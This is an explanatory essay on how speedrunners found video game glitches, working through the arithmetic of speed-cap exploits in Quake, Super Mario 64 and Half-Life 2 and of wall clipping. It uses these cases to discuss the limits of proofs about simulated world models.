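# Video game glitches found by speedrunners and automated testers, as evidence about errors in simulated worlds

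## How games compute motion, and what a glitch is

A glitch in a video game is behaviour that the developers did not intend, usually caused by an error in the program or in the data that describe a level. For example, a character may pass through a wall or run much faster than intended. Speedrunners try to finish a game, or part of it, as fast as possible under rules they have agreed on. Most players find glitches by accident, but speedrunners look for them because a glitch can save more time than any amount of practice.

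*We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity et al., 2025) dates speedrunning to the 1990s, when games began to record players' times. When the paper appeared, Speedrun.com, the most popular site for organising and sharing runs, had 2.4 million registered users and held more than 5.4 million runs. Games Done Quick, a series of charity marathons that broadcasts speedruns live, had raised over $50 million by then. Players are spread very unevenly across games, though. Hemmingsen (2020), in *Code is Law*, a philosophical study of speedrunning, counted over two thousand games with active players on the site, most of them with only one or two, so few games have been searched at all thoroughly for glitches.

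Studios and researchers have built software that plays games to find errors. Some of it uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, such as points scored or distance covered.

### One frame

Most games run without waiting for input, unlike a word processor, which spends most of its time waiting for the next key press. A programming textbook from Kansas State University describes them as real-time simulations of a world, in which the enemies keep walking whether or not the player moves. The program runs as a loop, and each pass through the loop is a frame. The *Game Loop* chapter of *Game Programming Patterns* divides each pass into processing input, advancing the simulation by one step and drawing the result. At 60 frames per second, all of this has to fit into about 16 milliseconds.

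The engine is the part of the program that updates positions, speeds and collisions. Suppose that a character in a two-dimensional game is running to the right and jumps towards a ledge. In one frame a typical engine works through these steps:

1. It reads the controller. Almost all console games do this once per frame, according to TASVideos, a site for computer-aided speedruns, so the timing of a button press has no finer unit than the frame.
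2. It updates the character's velocity. Holding a direction adds some speed, and gravity reduces the upward motion.
3. It moves the character by adding the velocity to the position.
4. It tests whether the character, in the new position, overlaps anything solid.
5. If there is an overlap, it pushes the character back out and usually cancels the speed that carried it in.
6. It triggers events: the character picks up a coin, takes damage from an enemy or reaches the exit of the level.

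Speed in such a program means distance per frame. *Super Mario 64*, a three-dimensional game that Nintendo released in 1996, runs at 30 frames per second, and Mario's speed is the number of units he moves in one frame.

According to Pomona College's course notes *Collision Detection*, the method of moving first and correcting afterwards assumes that objects move slowly relative to their own size and the size of obstacles, and that they jump instantaneously from their position in one frame to their position in the next. The game computes no positions in between, so a projectile that travels farther than the thickness of a wall in one frame can be in front of the wall at one test and behind it at the next. The correction can also cause problems when a character runs into a wall and a ceiling at once, because the character receives two pushes and its final position can depend on which one the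 engine applies first.

The test in step 4 also uses collision geometry, the invisible surfaces and shapes that determine what is solid, rather than the picture on the screen. The engine may treat a detailed character as a single box or a few points, and what looks like a continuous wall may be several rectangles side by side. The Pomona notes advise students to build their practice walls in pieces because some common bugs appear at the joins.

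Real engines vary these steps a good deal. *Celeste*, a two-dimensional game of running and jumping from 2018, stores positions as whole pixels. According to Maddy Makes Games' *Celeste & TowerFall Physics*, the engine adds up fractions of a pixel until they amount to a whole one, then moves the character one pixel at a time and checks for an obstacle before each move. A character therefore cannot skip past a thin wall, however fast it is going. *Super Mario 64* typically splits Mario's movement on the ground and in the air into four steps per frame. According to Ukikipedia, a wiki about the game, each step tests for floors and walls but not for objects or for warps, the triggers that send Mario to another area. The game therefore checks for walls at four points along Mario's path in each frame, but for coins at only one.

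The order of the steps also differs. In the classic Sonic games, the player's character runs its code before any other object, moves, and then checks for overlap with nearby objects. Sonic Retro's *SPG:Main Game Loop* gives this order the same importance as the events themselves.

### Same state, same inputs, same result

Most older games are deterministic. TASVideos puts the requirement this way: given a state and an input, the system always advances to the same next state, however often one goes back and tries again. In symbols,

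s(t+1) = f(s(t), i(t)),

where s(t) is the game state, meaning everything the game holds in memory at frame t, i(t) is the set of buttons down at that frame, and f is the program. A starting state and a list of inputs therefore fix an entire playthrough. *Doom*, the 1993 shooting game around which one of the first online speedrunning communities formed, made use of this. Its recordings contained only the player's inputs, which kept the files small enough to share easily, and anyone with the game could watch the run by feeding the inputs back in.

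Most of the apparent luck in these games comes from an algorithm whose output looks random to people. The algorithm starts from something like a clock value or the player's inputs. Hemmingsen reports that experienced players of the role-playing game *Final Fantasy VII* open and close a menu at particular places to change hidden variables and prevent "random" fights.

Games are less deterministic when they depend on something external, such as a network, a system clock or the way an operating system shares out processor time. Old consoles had little of this. According to TASVideos, their circuits always run deterministically, barring electrical faults or temperature-sensitive parts, while the optical disc drives of later consoles introduce variation. However, Alyosha, who writes emulators (programs that imitate a console), says in the forum thread *Console De-Verified* that problems with uninitialised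 memory are not especially rare in games for the Nintendo Entertainment System of the 1980s. Such a game reads memory that it never set, so it can behave differently each time the console is turned on. The equation still holds in that case, because only the starting state varies.

Some newer programs are nondeterministic by design because the length of each simulated step depends on how long the last frame took to compute. Game Programming Patterns gives the example of a bullet that crosses the screen in fifty updates on a fast computer and five on a slow one. Rounding errors accumulate differently on the two machines, so the bullet ends up in different places. The book recommends using a fixed step for the simulation and letting only the drawing rate vary with the machine's speed.

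In a deterministic game, the inputs that produced a glitch will produce it again for anyone, so people can share a glitch by sharing its inputs. Determinism also makes possible the tool-assisted speedrun (TAS), a recorded frame-by-frame list of inputs that its author builds with tools for pausing, rewinding and editing.

### Why engines take shortcuts

Early consoles had little memory and slow processors. Cook and colleagues worked with PICO-8, a modern program that imitates those conditions by limiting the length of a game's code and the space for its graphics, maps and sound. Some PICO-8 games, including the original version of *Celeste*, used so much of this allowance that they left almost no room for the researchers' additions. Programmers working within such tight limits have a reason to leave out any check that ordinary play seems not to need.

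Processing time was also limited. Developers of early games knew exactly which processor would run their code, and they wrote it to do just enough work in each frame. When the work took longer than a frame, the game lagged. One step then took two or more frames, and the program often didn't read the controller in the meantime. TASVideos attributes many glitches to this time limit, since fully correct code would often have been too slow.

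Faster hardware has relaxed the limit but not removed it. Physics engines still approximate the laws of mechanics in order to run in real time, and programmers keep the approximation stable with damping tuned to one step length. If the step length changes, objects can reach absurd speeds and fly into the air. Solving the equations of motion for the exact moment of contact would be perfectly precise, according to Pomona College's notes, but it makes computing time unpredictable, which is a serious problem for a program with only 16 milliseconds to spare. The notes recommend moving objects first and correcting afterwards as a good compromise between correctness, simplicity and speed, and warn that any numerical simulation will have instabilities and edge cases.

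Developers also had a commercial reason to keep programs running in states nobody had planned for. In the 1990s Sega failed games in its certification process if they crashed for any reason, according to Kotaku's *Developer Used Fake Secrets To Sneak Games Through Sega's Certification Process*. The developer Jon Burton had written code that displayed an error message when a bug crashed one of his games. According to Game Developer, he changed the code before submission so that it told players they had found a "secret" and moved them a level forward or back. Burton used the trick in *Mickey Mania*, *Toy Story* and *Sonic 3D Blast*, and players of the last game later discovered that jiggling the cartridge brought up the secret screen.

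Movement code follows the same policy in less obvious ways. According to Ukikipedia's outline of a frame, if *Super Mario 64* finds no floor beneath Mario, it ends his update early, before he can interact with objects. In *Celeste*, a moving block that squeezes a character against another solid destroys the character by default, because the engine doesn't allow overlap and there is nowhere else to put the character. Because games mostly keep running after they reach an impossible state instead of halting, speedrunners can explore what happens next.

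### Glitches, exploits and run categories

The computer executes a glitch the same way it executes everything else, so nothing in the program marks it as an error. It is an error only because the code does something people didn't expect. Scully-Blaker's *A Practiced Practice* describes this mismatch as one between implicit and explicit rules. An implicit rule is what the look of the game world suggests, such as that nobody can walk through a closed door. An explicit rule is what the program computes. Players can break only the implicit rules. In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* (1998), the explicit rule is that nobody can usually pass through doors, except that a well-timed sideways hop in one temple pushes the character slightly into the wall and lets him jump through.

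An exploit is a glitch or an oversight that somebody uses on purpose to gain something. How far a speedrunner may go in using them depends on the category of the run:

- Any% means reaching the end of the game by whatever route is fastest.
- 100% usually means finishing with most or all of the optional items and objectives complete.
- Glitchless categories rule out some or all glitches.

Communities add categories to suit the game. *Super Mario 64* has separate categories for collecting 120, 70, 16, 1 and 0 stars. Other games have a "No Out Of Bounds" category, in which runners must stay inside the space the designers meant them to use.

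Hemmingsen knows of no speedrun category, even among those called "glitchless", that excludes all glitches or even most of them. Runners exclude the ones that would remove challenges they enjoy. Runs can still be very short under such restrictions. The record in the "No Major Glitches" category for *Morrowind*, a role-playing game with nearly 450 quests, was 4 minutes and 56 seconds. When players of *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City* found a way to jump straight to the closing credits, the any% record fell from about 53 minutes to 12, and the community added a category that bans the trick while keeping the old one. Comparing times in the two categories gives a fair measure of how much time the glitch saves.

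### Code as physics

Speedrunners have strict rules and exclude players who break them, but people outside the hobby often regard their use of glitches as cheating. Hemmingsen argues that speedrunners see it differently because they treat a game's code as its physics, not its rules.

The argument starts from the claim that a speedrun is a different game from the one the developers sold, invented by players and played inside the same software. On this view, the developers are like the builders of a swimming pool, who have no authority over the races people hold in it. The code then works like a law of nature, which determines what is possible but not what is allowed. Hemmingsen compares a glitch to the Fosbury Flop, the high-jump technique in which Dick Fosbury used ordinary physics in a way other jumpers had not thought of.

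Speedrunning rules limit how players may act on a game's physics. Runners may not alter the code, tilt the cartridge in its slot to disturb the console, read the machine's memory during a run, or use a controller that repeats button presses automatically. They also may not splice recordings together to fake a single run.

The analogy between code and physics fits cheat codes less well. These are secret inputs that developers deliberately include to let players skip levels or make a character invulnerable. They are part of the shipped code, so if code is physics they should be legal, yet speedrunners ban them. Hemmingsen answers that speedrunners value subverting the designers' intentions above knowledge of the game, and knowledge above skill. Using a cheat code doesn't subvert those intentions, because the designers wanted it to work. This describes the practice well enough, but it means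 that the designers' intentions still matter to speedrunners, since a player who disregarded them would have no reason to refuse a cheat code. The analogy works best for glitches, and Hemmingsen calls it figurative.

He also points out where the two sorts of physics differ. A rugby player is unlikely to find a way to walk through an opponent, but game code is only good enough for play within the range its programmers had in mind, and outside that range the results can be extreme. One of the makers of *Quake Done Quick*, an early series of speedrun films, called the work "experimental physics in a whole new universe", a phrase that Scully-Blaker repeats. The ban on tampering makes these experiments useful as evidence, because a valid run shows something the unmodified program will do in response to a player's inputs.

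### World models

A world model is a simulation or mathematical description of an environment that people or machines use to predict the results of actions. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the model allows. Some researchers propose combining the two by describing the world in which an AI system will act and then proving that the system is safe in that world. Such a proof covers only what the description covers. For example, one could prove that nothing in a game ever passes through a wall by assuming that everything moves slowly relative to the thickness of the walls. The proof would be sound, but a projectile fast enough to violate the assumption would still pass through.

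A game doesn't have to match the real world, so its errors are departures from what its designers intended, whereas a world model can also be wrong about nature. The makers of either kind of simulation cannot test every case. For some games, many motivated people have spent decades looking for the cases the makers missed, and have kept detailed records of what they found. The question is what their search shows about simulations that people need to trust.

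## Gaining speed beyond the intended limit

A speed cap is a rule in the engine meant to keep a character's speed below a maximum. Designers choose the width of a gap or the length of a level with some top speed in mind, and many collision tests become unreliable above a certain speed. Players have broken the cap in many games, and they have explained the arithmetic in detail for three cases: steering in the air in *Quake*, jumping backwards in *Super Mario 64*, and a fix to *Half-Life 2* that made players faster. In each game, the cap acts on a quantity that matches the character's speed in ordinary play, but players found a way of moving that makes the two differ.

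### Steering in the air in *Quake*

*Quake* is a first-person shooting game that id Software released in 1996, and QuakeWorld is its version for online play. QWiki's *QW physics air* goes through the QuakeWorld code that moves a player in the air. Speeds here are in units per second, and the nominal limit in team games is 320. Leaving gravity aside, the engine works through these steps in each frame:

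1. It combines the movement keys with the direction of view to get the horizontal direction in which the player wants to go, and a wished speed of at most 320.
2. It cuts the wished speed to 30.
3. It works out how much of the player's current velocity already lies along the wished direction. For a player moving at speed v, at an angle γ to that direction, this component is v·cos γ.
4. It subtracts the component from 30. If the result is zero or less, the velocity stays as it is.
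5. Otherwise it adds a push of that size in the wished direction. The code also has an upper limit on the push, but at 77 frames per second this is 41.6 units, which is too high to matter for the pushes below.

A player who is motionless in mid-air and presses forward immediately reaches a speed of 30, then gains no more. A player already flying forward at 320 gains nothing by holding the forward key, because 320 is more than 30. In both cases the rule works as a cap, presumably meant to let players adjust a jump slightly without being able to run in mid-air.

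Now suppose that the player asks for a direction at right angles to the direction of travel. The component along the wished direction is zero, whatever the player's speed, so the engine adds the full 30. The old velocity and the push are two sides of a right-angled triangle and the new velocity is the third, which gives

v_new² = v² + 30².

At 320 units per second, one such frame raises the speed to 321.4. For other angles the push is 30 − v·cos γ, and the law of cosines gives v_new² = v² + 30² − (v·cos γ)². The gain is largest at a right angle, where the last term is zero.

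By turning a little in every frame, a player can keep the wished direction at right angles to the changing velocity and collect the gain each time. Starting from rest, v² is 900 after one frame, 1,800 after two and 900n after n. If each frame lasts T seconds, a time t contains t/T frames, so

v(t) = 30·√(t/T).

With T = 0.013 seconds, which is about 77 frames per second, reaching 640 takes (640/30)² ≈ 455 frames, or 5.9 seconds. A player who takes off at a running speed of 320 needs only 4.4 seconds. The formula has no maximum, although progress slows down, because doubling the speed takes four times as long. A speed of 2,000 takes 58 seconds. (QWiki gives this time for a speed of 200, which must be a slip for 2,000, since the formula reaches 200 in 0.6 seconds.)

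These times are a lower bound that no human player will match. At a speed of 320, the ideal path turns 5.4 degrees each frame, or more than 400 degrees per second, and a player who kept turning the same way would fly in a small circle. Players therefore alternate between turning left and right, a technique known as air strafing.

KZ-Rush, a site for players who practise jumping in *Counter-Strike*, calculated how precise the steering has to be. It used the code of *Half-Life*, Valve's 1998 shooting game, which has the same rule and the same figure of 30. *Half-Life*'s other settings limit the push to 25 units per frame at 100 frames per second, which moves the best angle slightly below 90 degrees. At a speed of 275, the player gains speed only if the angle is between 83.74 and 92.61 degrees. Below that range nothing happens, and above it the player slows down. At 340, the range narrows to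 between 84.94 and 92.11 degrees, and the best possible gain drops from more than 1.5 units per frame to about 1.3.

The allowance of 30 also applies per frame, not per second, so a player whose computer runs shorter frames gets more pushes each second. According to QWiki, acceleration is 7.7% greater at 77 frames per second than at 72.

### Why players keep jumping

On the ground, friction limits the same trick. In *Half-Life* at 100 frames per second, friction removes 4% of a runner's speed each frame. Someone running straight ahead at 250 drops to 240, and the acceleration code then restores the lost 10.

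The ground code in *Quake* also limits only the component of velocity along the wished direction, this time to 320, so a player who turns while running can exceed 320 without leaving the floor. But friction removes a fixed percentage of the speed each frame, so the loss grows as the player gets faster. With the QuakeWorld settings and T = 0.013, the best possible turn adds about 24,900 to v² per frame, while friction removes about 10% of v². The two balance when v² is about 246,000, a speed of 496, which agrees with the figure in QWiki's *QW physics ground*. There is no friction in the air, so nothing offsets the gain there.

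Landing normally brings friction back. *The Mathematics of B-Hopping* (2019) explains that players can avoid this because the program handles a jump before it applies friction. If the player presses jump in the frame of landing, the character is already airborne when the program reaches the friction step, and loses no speed. Hopping continuously in this way is called bunny hopping. Combined with air strafing, it lets a player gain speed over a whole level, though the paper points out that the player never technically breaks the speed limit.

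### The backwards long jump in *Super Mario 64*

*Super Mario 64* stores Mario's horizontal speed as a number that is positive when he moves forward and negative when he moves backward. Speeds are in units per frame, at 30 frames per second. A long jump is a low, far leap that Mario makes from a crouch while running.

Fans have reconstructed the game's source code from the finished program. The Cutting Room Floor's *Bugs:Super Mario 64 (Nintendo 64)* quotes the lines that run when a long jump starts. They multiply Mario's speed by 1.5 and reduce any result above 48 to 48. A forward speed of 40 becomes 60, which the game then cuts to 48. The code has no matching limit for speeds below −48, so a backward speed of −40 becomes −60 and is not reduced.

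This doesn't yet explain the glitch, because a player can long-jump backwards across an open field all day without getting any faster. Ready Steady Yeti raised this puzzle on the TASVideos forum after several people had answered that backward speed simply has no cap. MKDasher, another member, replied with an outline of the code that runs while Mario is in the air, and credited a player called Tyler with finding nearly all of the formulas. In each frame of a long jump, the game does the following:

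1. It moves Mario's speed 0.35 closer to zero.
2. It adds up to 1.5 in the direction of the joystick.
3. If the speed is now above 48, it subtracts 1. If the speed is below −16, it adds 2.

Ukikipedia's *Straining* gives the same figures. When Mario is flying backwards faster than 16 and the player holds the stick fully back, the stick adds 1.5 of backward speed per frame, while the two kinds of drag remove 0.35 and 2. Mario so loses 0.85 per frame even with the best possible input. Ukikipedia calls this a soft cap because drag gradually brings the speed back to 16, whereas the hard cap sets forward speed to 48 at take-off.

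Whether Mario gains or loses depends on how long he stays in the air. Let b be his backward speed just before a jump, 16 or more, and n the number of frames until he can jump again. At the end he is moving at

1.5b − 0.85n,

which is greater than b if n is less than about 0.59b. At b = 16 this allows nine frames, or 0.3 seconds. Ukikipedia's *Speed-TAS Encyclopedia* puts the requirement at less than about eight frames, with an editor's note asking somebody to verify the number. An ordinary long jump on level ground lasts much longer than that. Each jump raises the speed from 16 to 24, and drag brings it back to 16 before Mario lands.

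Players therefore need something that ends the jump early. On a staircase, Mario moves backwards over the next step, and the engine snaps him up onto it as soon as he has left the ground. A steep slope works the same way, and a rising lift catches him from below. Under a low ceiling, he hits his head and starts to fall sooner. Ukikipedia also describes a sideways version that doesn't need a long staircase, in which Mario switches between two floors of slightly different heights. Stairs can fail if the invisible walls of the steps stick out and stop him from reaching the next one. Players can keep jumping on a lift for as long as it rises, without running out of steps after a few metres.

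According to TASVideos, players can make 15 of these jumps per second. If each jump takes two frames and drag removes 0.85 per frame, a jump that starts at speed b ends at 1.5b − 1.7. Starting from 16, Mario's speed rises to 22, 32, 46, 67 and 99 over the first five jumps. After ten jumps, or two thirds of a second, he reaches 730 units per frame, fifteen times the forward cap. Drag is a fixed amount and the gain is a percentage, so drag soon has little effect. The increase per jump rises from 39% toward 50%, close to the 45 to 50% that TASVideos reports.

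Each jump multiplies the player's speed, so small differences in starting speed matter a great deal. The game applies the drag of 2 only beyond −16, and it checks the speed after adding the effect of the stick. A player moving backwards at 15.5 who holds the stick fully back therefore goes past 16, and the drag slows them to 14.65 by the end of the frame. By tilting the stick slightly less, the player can reach 15.99 instead. Players who make tool-assisted runs aim for exactly that speed before the first jump.

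The game stores Mario's speed as a floating-point number, which can hold extremely large values. Ukikipedia's *Speed* (2023) puts the limit at about 3 × 10³⁸, beyond which Mario's next position is too large to store and the game crashes. At 15 jumps per second, the formula gives a time of about 14 seconds to reach this limit. Mario can pass through doors and some walls at far lower speeds.

According to an earlier version of the *Speed* page, the developers had forgotten to cap negative speed. In August 2023 an editor changed this to say that they had usually given it only a soft cap, which fits the code better. The developers did write a rule against excessive backward speed, and it works unless the ground interrupts the jump. But a hard cap is missing elsewhere too. The Cutting Room Floor quotes code for riding on a turtle shell that reduces any speed above 64 to 64 but sets no lower limit,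 so Mario can build up backward speed on a steep slope. It also describes a way to make Koopa the Quick, a turtle who races against Mario, gain enormous speed, again because nothing limits negative values.

Forward speed can also exceed the intended limit. Above 48 units per frame, the stick adds 1.5 to Mario's speed each frame and drag removes only 1.35, so he gains 0.15 for every frame he stays in the air. In normal play he lands too soon to gain much. But players have found places where a wall or ledge holds him in place while the game still treats him as airborne, and there his speed rises by 4.5 every second. Reaching the 730 in the example above would take about two and a half minutes.

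### A speed cap that accelerates players

In the original version of Valve's *Half-Life 2* (2004), which runs on the Source engine, each jump gave the player a small forward boost while the forward key was down, and the boosts added up from one jump to the next. Players used this form of bunny hopping to cross levels quickly. In October 2007 Valve released *The Orange Box*, a collection that included *Half-Life 2*, and changed the jump code to stop the boosts from accumulating.

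SourceRuns, a community that speedruns games on this engine, explains the new code on its wiki. When the player jumps, the engine goes through these steps:

1. It sets a limit M by taking the player's normal speed and adding 10% if the player is crouching or sprinting and 50% otherwise. The normal crouching speed is 190, so the limit for a crouched jump is 209 units per second.
2. It calculates the boost A, which is the same percentage of the speed that the movement keys ask for.
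3. It adds A to the player's actual horizontal speed v. If the total is above M, it subtracts the excess from the boost.
4. It adds the boost to the player's velocity in the direction in which the player is facing. If the player is holding the back key, it reverses the sign first.

The excess in step 3 is A + v − M, so the corrected boost is A − (A + v − M) = M − v. This is negative for a player above the limit. If the player is facing the direction of travel, the boost slows them to v + (M − v) = M, which is the limit, as Valve intended.

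Now suppose that the player is moving backwards with no movement keys down. The brake still acts against the direction in which the player is facing, which means that it pushes backwards, the way the player is already going. The new speed is

v + (v − M) = 2v − M,

a rule that SourceRuns' *Accelerated Back Hopping* also gives. A player can start with a sprinting jump at 352, turn round in the air and crouch. With the limit at 209, perfectly timed jumps then give speeds of 495, 781 and 1,353. (SourceRuns and Momentum Mod's *Ahop*, a guide for a game built around these techniques, print 1,360 and 1,333 for the last figure. Both numbers are arithmetic slips, which begin with a third correction of 579 instead of 572.) The part of the speed above the limit doubles with each jump: 143, 286, 572, 1,144.

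The glitch adds more speed when the limit is lower. A player who starts at a speed of 352 reaches 419 on the first jump if running, where the limit is 285. The same jump reaches 479 if the player is walking, where the limit is 225, and 495 if crouching. SourceRuns therefore recommends crouching.

Players can also do this facing forwards. If they press the back key as they jump, step 4 reverses the sign of the boost, and the brake becomes a push of the same size in the direction of travel. This is harder because they have to tap the key at the right moment, and holding it longer slows them in the air. These techniques are collectively called accelerated hopping.

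The brake fails for sideways movement too. If θ is the angle between the direction of travel and the direction in which the player is facing, the speed after the jump is given by

v_new² = v² + (v − M)² − 2v(v − M)·cos θ.

At θ = 90° the last term is zero, leaving the *Quake* formula with v − M in place of 30. A crouched player moving sideways at 352 ends up at 380. At 352, the brake slows only players facing within about 78 degrees of their direction of travel.

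On October 10, 2007, the day *The Orange Box* came out, a speedrunner called Spider-Waffle noticed his speed shooting up while he hopped backwards, but attached no importance to it. On October 17 a player called Hlook posted the glitch on a *Half-Life 2* speedrunning forum with a recording, and another member had named it by the next day. Spider-Waffle worked it out independently and wrote about it on a different site on October 20: "You really do have to be going backwards for it to work." Players need no special tools to find it. According to SourceRuns, first-time players still stumble on it by jumping backwards. Valve's testers could have found it the same way, though the record doesn't show whether any of them did.

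The glitch does not occur in *Team Fortress 2*, which people play against each other online. In the code that Valve published in 2013, the jump boost runs only in single-player games. Momentum Mod takes this as a sign that Valve left the glitch in deliberately. The check fits that reading, but Valve could also have added it only to keep the boost itself out of online matches.

### What the caps limit

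None of these caps limits speed itself. The air code in *Quake* limits only the component of velocity in a direction the player chooses. *Super Mario 64* caps Mario's signed speed value only on the positive side, although a large negative value moves him just as far. *Half-Life 2* does measure the player's true horizontal speed and correctly detects when it is too high, but it then applies the correction along the direction of view, on the assumption that players run the way they look.

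Each of these quantities is a proxy for what the designers cared about, and in ordinary play it is a good one. Someone who runs straight ahead in *Quake* is moving in the wished direction, so the component of velocity in that direction equals the speed. Mario mostly runs forwards. Programmers who test a cap by holding the forward key and checking the speed will find that it works, but repeating the test won't teach them anything about the other directions.

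One could also prove that the *Quake* rule works as written. In every frame of a bunny-hopping run, no push raises the component of velocity along the wished direction above 30. This holds for all inputs and speeds, but it does not limit the speed itself, because the wished direction can change in the next frame. A limit on each step bounds the total only if the steps cannot add up in a direction the limit does not cover.

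How serious the gap is depends on how the gain changes as speed rises. In *Quake*, each push adds the same amount to v², so the gain per frame shrinks as the player gets faster. In *Super Mario 64*, the gain is half of Mario's current speed. In *Half-Life 2*, it is the whole excess over the limit, because the engine brakes harder the further a player is above it. That is sensible for a brake, but when the force is applied in the wrong direction, a small excess grows faster and faster.

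Some caps in the same games do hold. When Mario falls into water at high speed, he keeps about a quarter of that speed while he plunges, but as soon as he begins to swim slowly, the game sets his speed to 27.5, regardless of how much remained. TASVideos calls this an absolute cap. With a convergent cap, such as the drag at −16, the speed only drifts towards the limit. Mario's falling speed also has an absolute cap, at 75 units per frame. Both rules act directly on the number the game uses to move him, without relying on an assumption about what the player is doing.

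Developers sometimes want characters to exceed running speed. In *Super Mario 64*, cannons and wind set Mario's speed separately, and a cap at running speed applied everywhere would cancel their effect. So developers attach caps to particular actions, such as a long jump or a push in the air, and each action then needs its own correct rule.

A speed cap can easily miss a direction of movement, as later Mario games show. According to Super Mario Wiki, characters in *Super Mario 3D Land* (2011) and *Super Mario 3D World* (2013) can still long-jump backwards, but the games cap their speed unless they move sideways. TASVideos describes how a character in *3D World* can keep a forward speed above the soft cap, add sideways speed, and carry the combined speed into the next action as forward speed. The squares of the two speeds add up, as they do in *Quake*.

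Source has a separate velocity limit that stops this runaway growth, but only at 3,500 units per second, about ten times the speed of a sprinting jump. By the formula, a crouched player starting at 352 units per second would pass that limit on the fifth jump. A player in the forum thread *Talking about the speed of ABH in HL2 4104(probably) and later* reached it, found that the speed would go no higher, and asked whether the limit could be removed.

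## Passing through walls and leaving the level

Speedrunners call it clipping when a character passes through a surface the designers meant to be solid. Some clips require enormous speed, but several others work at an ordinary running pace. The engine moves the character, tests for overlap and pushes the character back out, and each of these steps can fail in a different way. Other clips come from an error in the level data or from a move that the engine never tests.

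### Moving too far in one step

A wall in *Super Mario 64* is a flat triangle with no thickness. According to Ukikipedia's *Surface* (2018), its hitbox, the region where it affects Mario, extends 50 units in front of the surface and 50 units behind. If Mario is inside this region when the game checks his position, the game moves him to the front edge.

A player who runs straight at a wall therefore stops 50 units in front of it. To get through, Mario's next tested position has to lie at least 50 units behind the surface, which is 100 units further on. Since the game tests for walls four times per frame, he has to cover the 100 units in a quarter of a frame, and the speed he needs is

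v = 4 × (50 + 50) = 400 units per frame.

If the character hits the wall at an angle θ from head-on, only part of his speed carries him into it, so the speed needed to pass through it rises from 400 to 400/cos θ, or about 566 at 45 degrees.

The notes to a tool-assisted run on TASVideos (2016) derive the same threshold, because Mario had to stay below it in one place. There he had to squeeze past the corner of a clock, at about 1.5 degrees from head-on, without going through the wall. The trick worked only at speeds between 393.7 and 400.1 units per frame, and it saved one frame.

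At the forward speed cap of 48, Mario moves 12 units per step, less than an eighth of what a clip needs, so the wall test is reliable at the speeds the designers expected. With backwards long jumps, his speed passes 400 on the ninth jump, after about 0.6 seconds, by the formula in the previous section. According to TASVideos, he can then go through obstacles including doors that require stars or a key and the iron gates of the first course.

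In water, the game moves Mario in one step per frame instead of four, but the hitbox it applies afterwards extends 110 units in each direction. The threshold for passing through a wall is therefore 220 units per frame. Without the thicker hitbox, it would be 100.

Moving obstacles can also skip past the player. In *Super Mario Bros.*, Nintendo's two-dimensional game from 1985, rotating bars of fire sometimes move too far in one frame to hurt Mario, according to TASVideos.

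Mario himself moves too slowly to skip a block in *Super Mario Bros.* SMBpedia's *Movement* gives his top running speed as 40 subpixels (sixteenths of a pixel) per frame, or 2.5 pixels, and a block is 16 pixels wide. Players who want to get through a wall have to use the correction instead.

### A push in the wrong direction

When a character overlaps a wall, the amount of overlap doesn't determine which way to push it out, so the program needs a record of which side the character came from or a rule for guessing it. Suppose the character's edge lies in the twelfth of a block's sixteen columns of pixels. If the character came from the left, it is twelve pixels deep and has to move twelve pixels left, but if it came from the right, it is five pixels deep and has to move five pixels right. *Map Collision Eject*, a discussion among people who program games for the Nintendo Entertainment System,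 gives a separate calculation for each side.

When Mario enters a wall in midair in *Super Mario Bros.*, the game pushes him opposite to the direction the player is steering, according to TASVideos. This works for a player who holds right and runs into a wall on the right, because the game pushes Mario left, back out of the wall. But if the player switches to left as soon as Mario has entered the wall, the game pushes him right, deeper into it.

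On the ground the rule is different. Steering has no effect, and the game looks at where Mario's upper body is in relation to the left edge of the wall. If part of it sticks out, the game pushes him left. Otherwise it pushes him right, even if the way out on the left is much shorter. Players combine the two rules to walk through a wall below a solid ceiling:

1. They jump so that Mario enters the wall just under the ceiling and gets a foothold there.
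2. They jump again at once and steer away from the wall, so that the correction takes him further in.
3. They repeat this, usually three or four times in all, until his upper body is inside.
4. They walk to the right, and the correction now helps him along.

Mario enlarged by a mushroom needs only one ducking jump, because his head ends up inside the ceiling when he stands. Without a ceiling the trick is much harder. Mario has to be at least 3 pixels inside the wall on the first frame he touches it, and players prepare by tapping left for one frame during the run-up, which shifts his position by one subpixel.

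Forward, Limmer and colleagues (2024) classified 237 glitches in four Mario games by the programming error behind them in *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms*. They found no existing category for this wall glitch, so they created "improper correction of illegal state", in which an attempt to repair one error causes another. They say Mario goes through the wall because he turns round just before he enters it. They worked from what the glitches look like in play, not from the code. The rules on TASVideos are more precise because they separate steering in the air from body position on the ground.

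The same correction allows the wall jump, an unintended move in *Super Mario Bros.* in which Mario jumps a second time off the side of a wall. When he hits a wall at speed, he goes slightly into it before the game pushes him out, and in that moment the game still checks for solid ground under his feet. The wall is made of separate blocks, so if his feet are level with the top of one, the check finds ground and the player can jump. Forward and colleagues attribute the glitch to the jump code finishing before the code that corrects Mario's position.

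The wall jump seems to depend partly on luck because players can't see Mario's exact position, which the game tracks in sixteenths of a pixel, or subpixels. *Super Mario Bros. 1 bugs and mechanics explained*, by -7, a fan who worked from the game's code, reports that Mario has to be 2 pixels inside the upper block and moving at 17 subpixels per frame or more. At 16 he moves exactly one pixel every frame, while at 17 he moves two whole pixels only if he starts from the last of the sixteen subpixel positions. The same run-up therefore appears to work on one attempt and fail on the next. At higher speeds the jump often happens by accident.

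Two corrections in the same step can also carry a character through a wall. *Super Mario 64* tests nearby walls one after another, and if one wall pushes Mario's target position, the game tests the next wall against the new position. At a corner, the push from one wall can therefore move him deeper into another. This is probably how the player pannenkoek2012, quoted by Kotaku Australia, clips through two walls at a corner with a speed below 400.

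In April 2024, Alexpalix1, a maker of tool-assisted runs, used a double push beside a sign near the start of the course Hazy Maze Cave to send Mario past a wall and down into a cavern. He normally reaches that cavern by crossing most of the level. The trick saves a second or two, and players thought it was too precise for a human to perform. According to GamesRadar+ (2025), the speedrunner Bubzia did it blindfolded in February 2025.

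### Moves the engine never tests

Game engines also move characters for reasons other than running and jumping, and programmers can easily forget to check these moves. The best-known case in *Super Mario 64* involves MIPS, a yellow rabbit in the castle basement. Mario takes up more room while holding the rabbit, so the game moves him back a little when he puts it down. Forward and colleagues explain that the game makes sure Mario is inside the level while he holds the rabbit but doesn't check the place it moves him to. If he puts the rabbit down with his back against a door, he ends up on the other side.

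Security engineers call this kind of error "time of check to time of use", meaning that a program tests something and then acts on the result after the situation has changed. Here, the test was correct for Mario's position when the game ran it.

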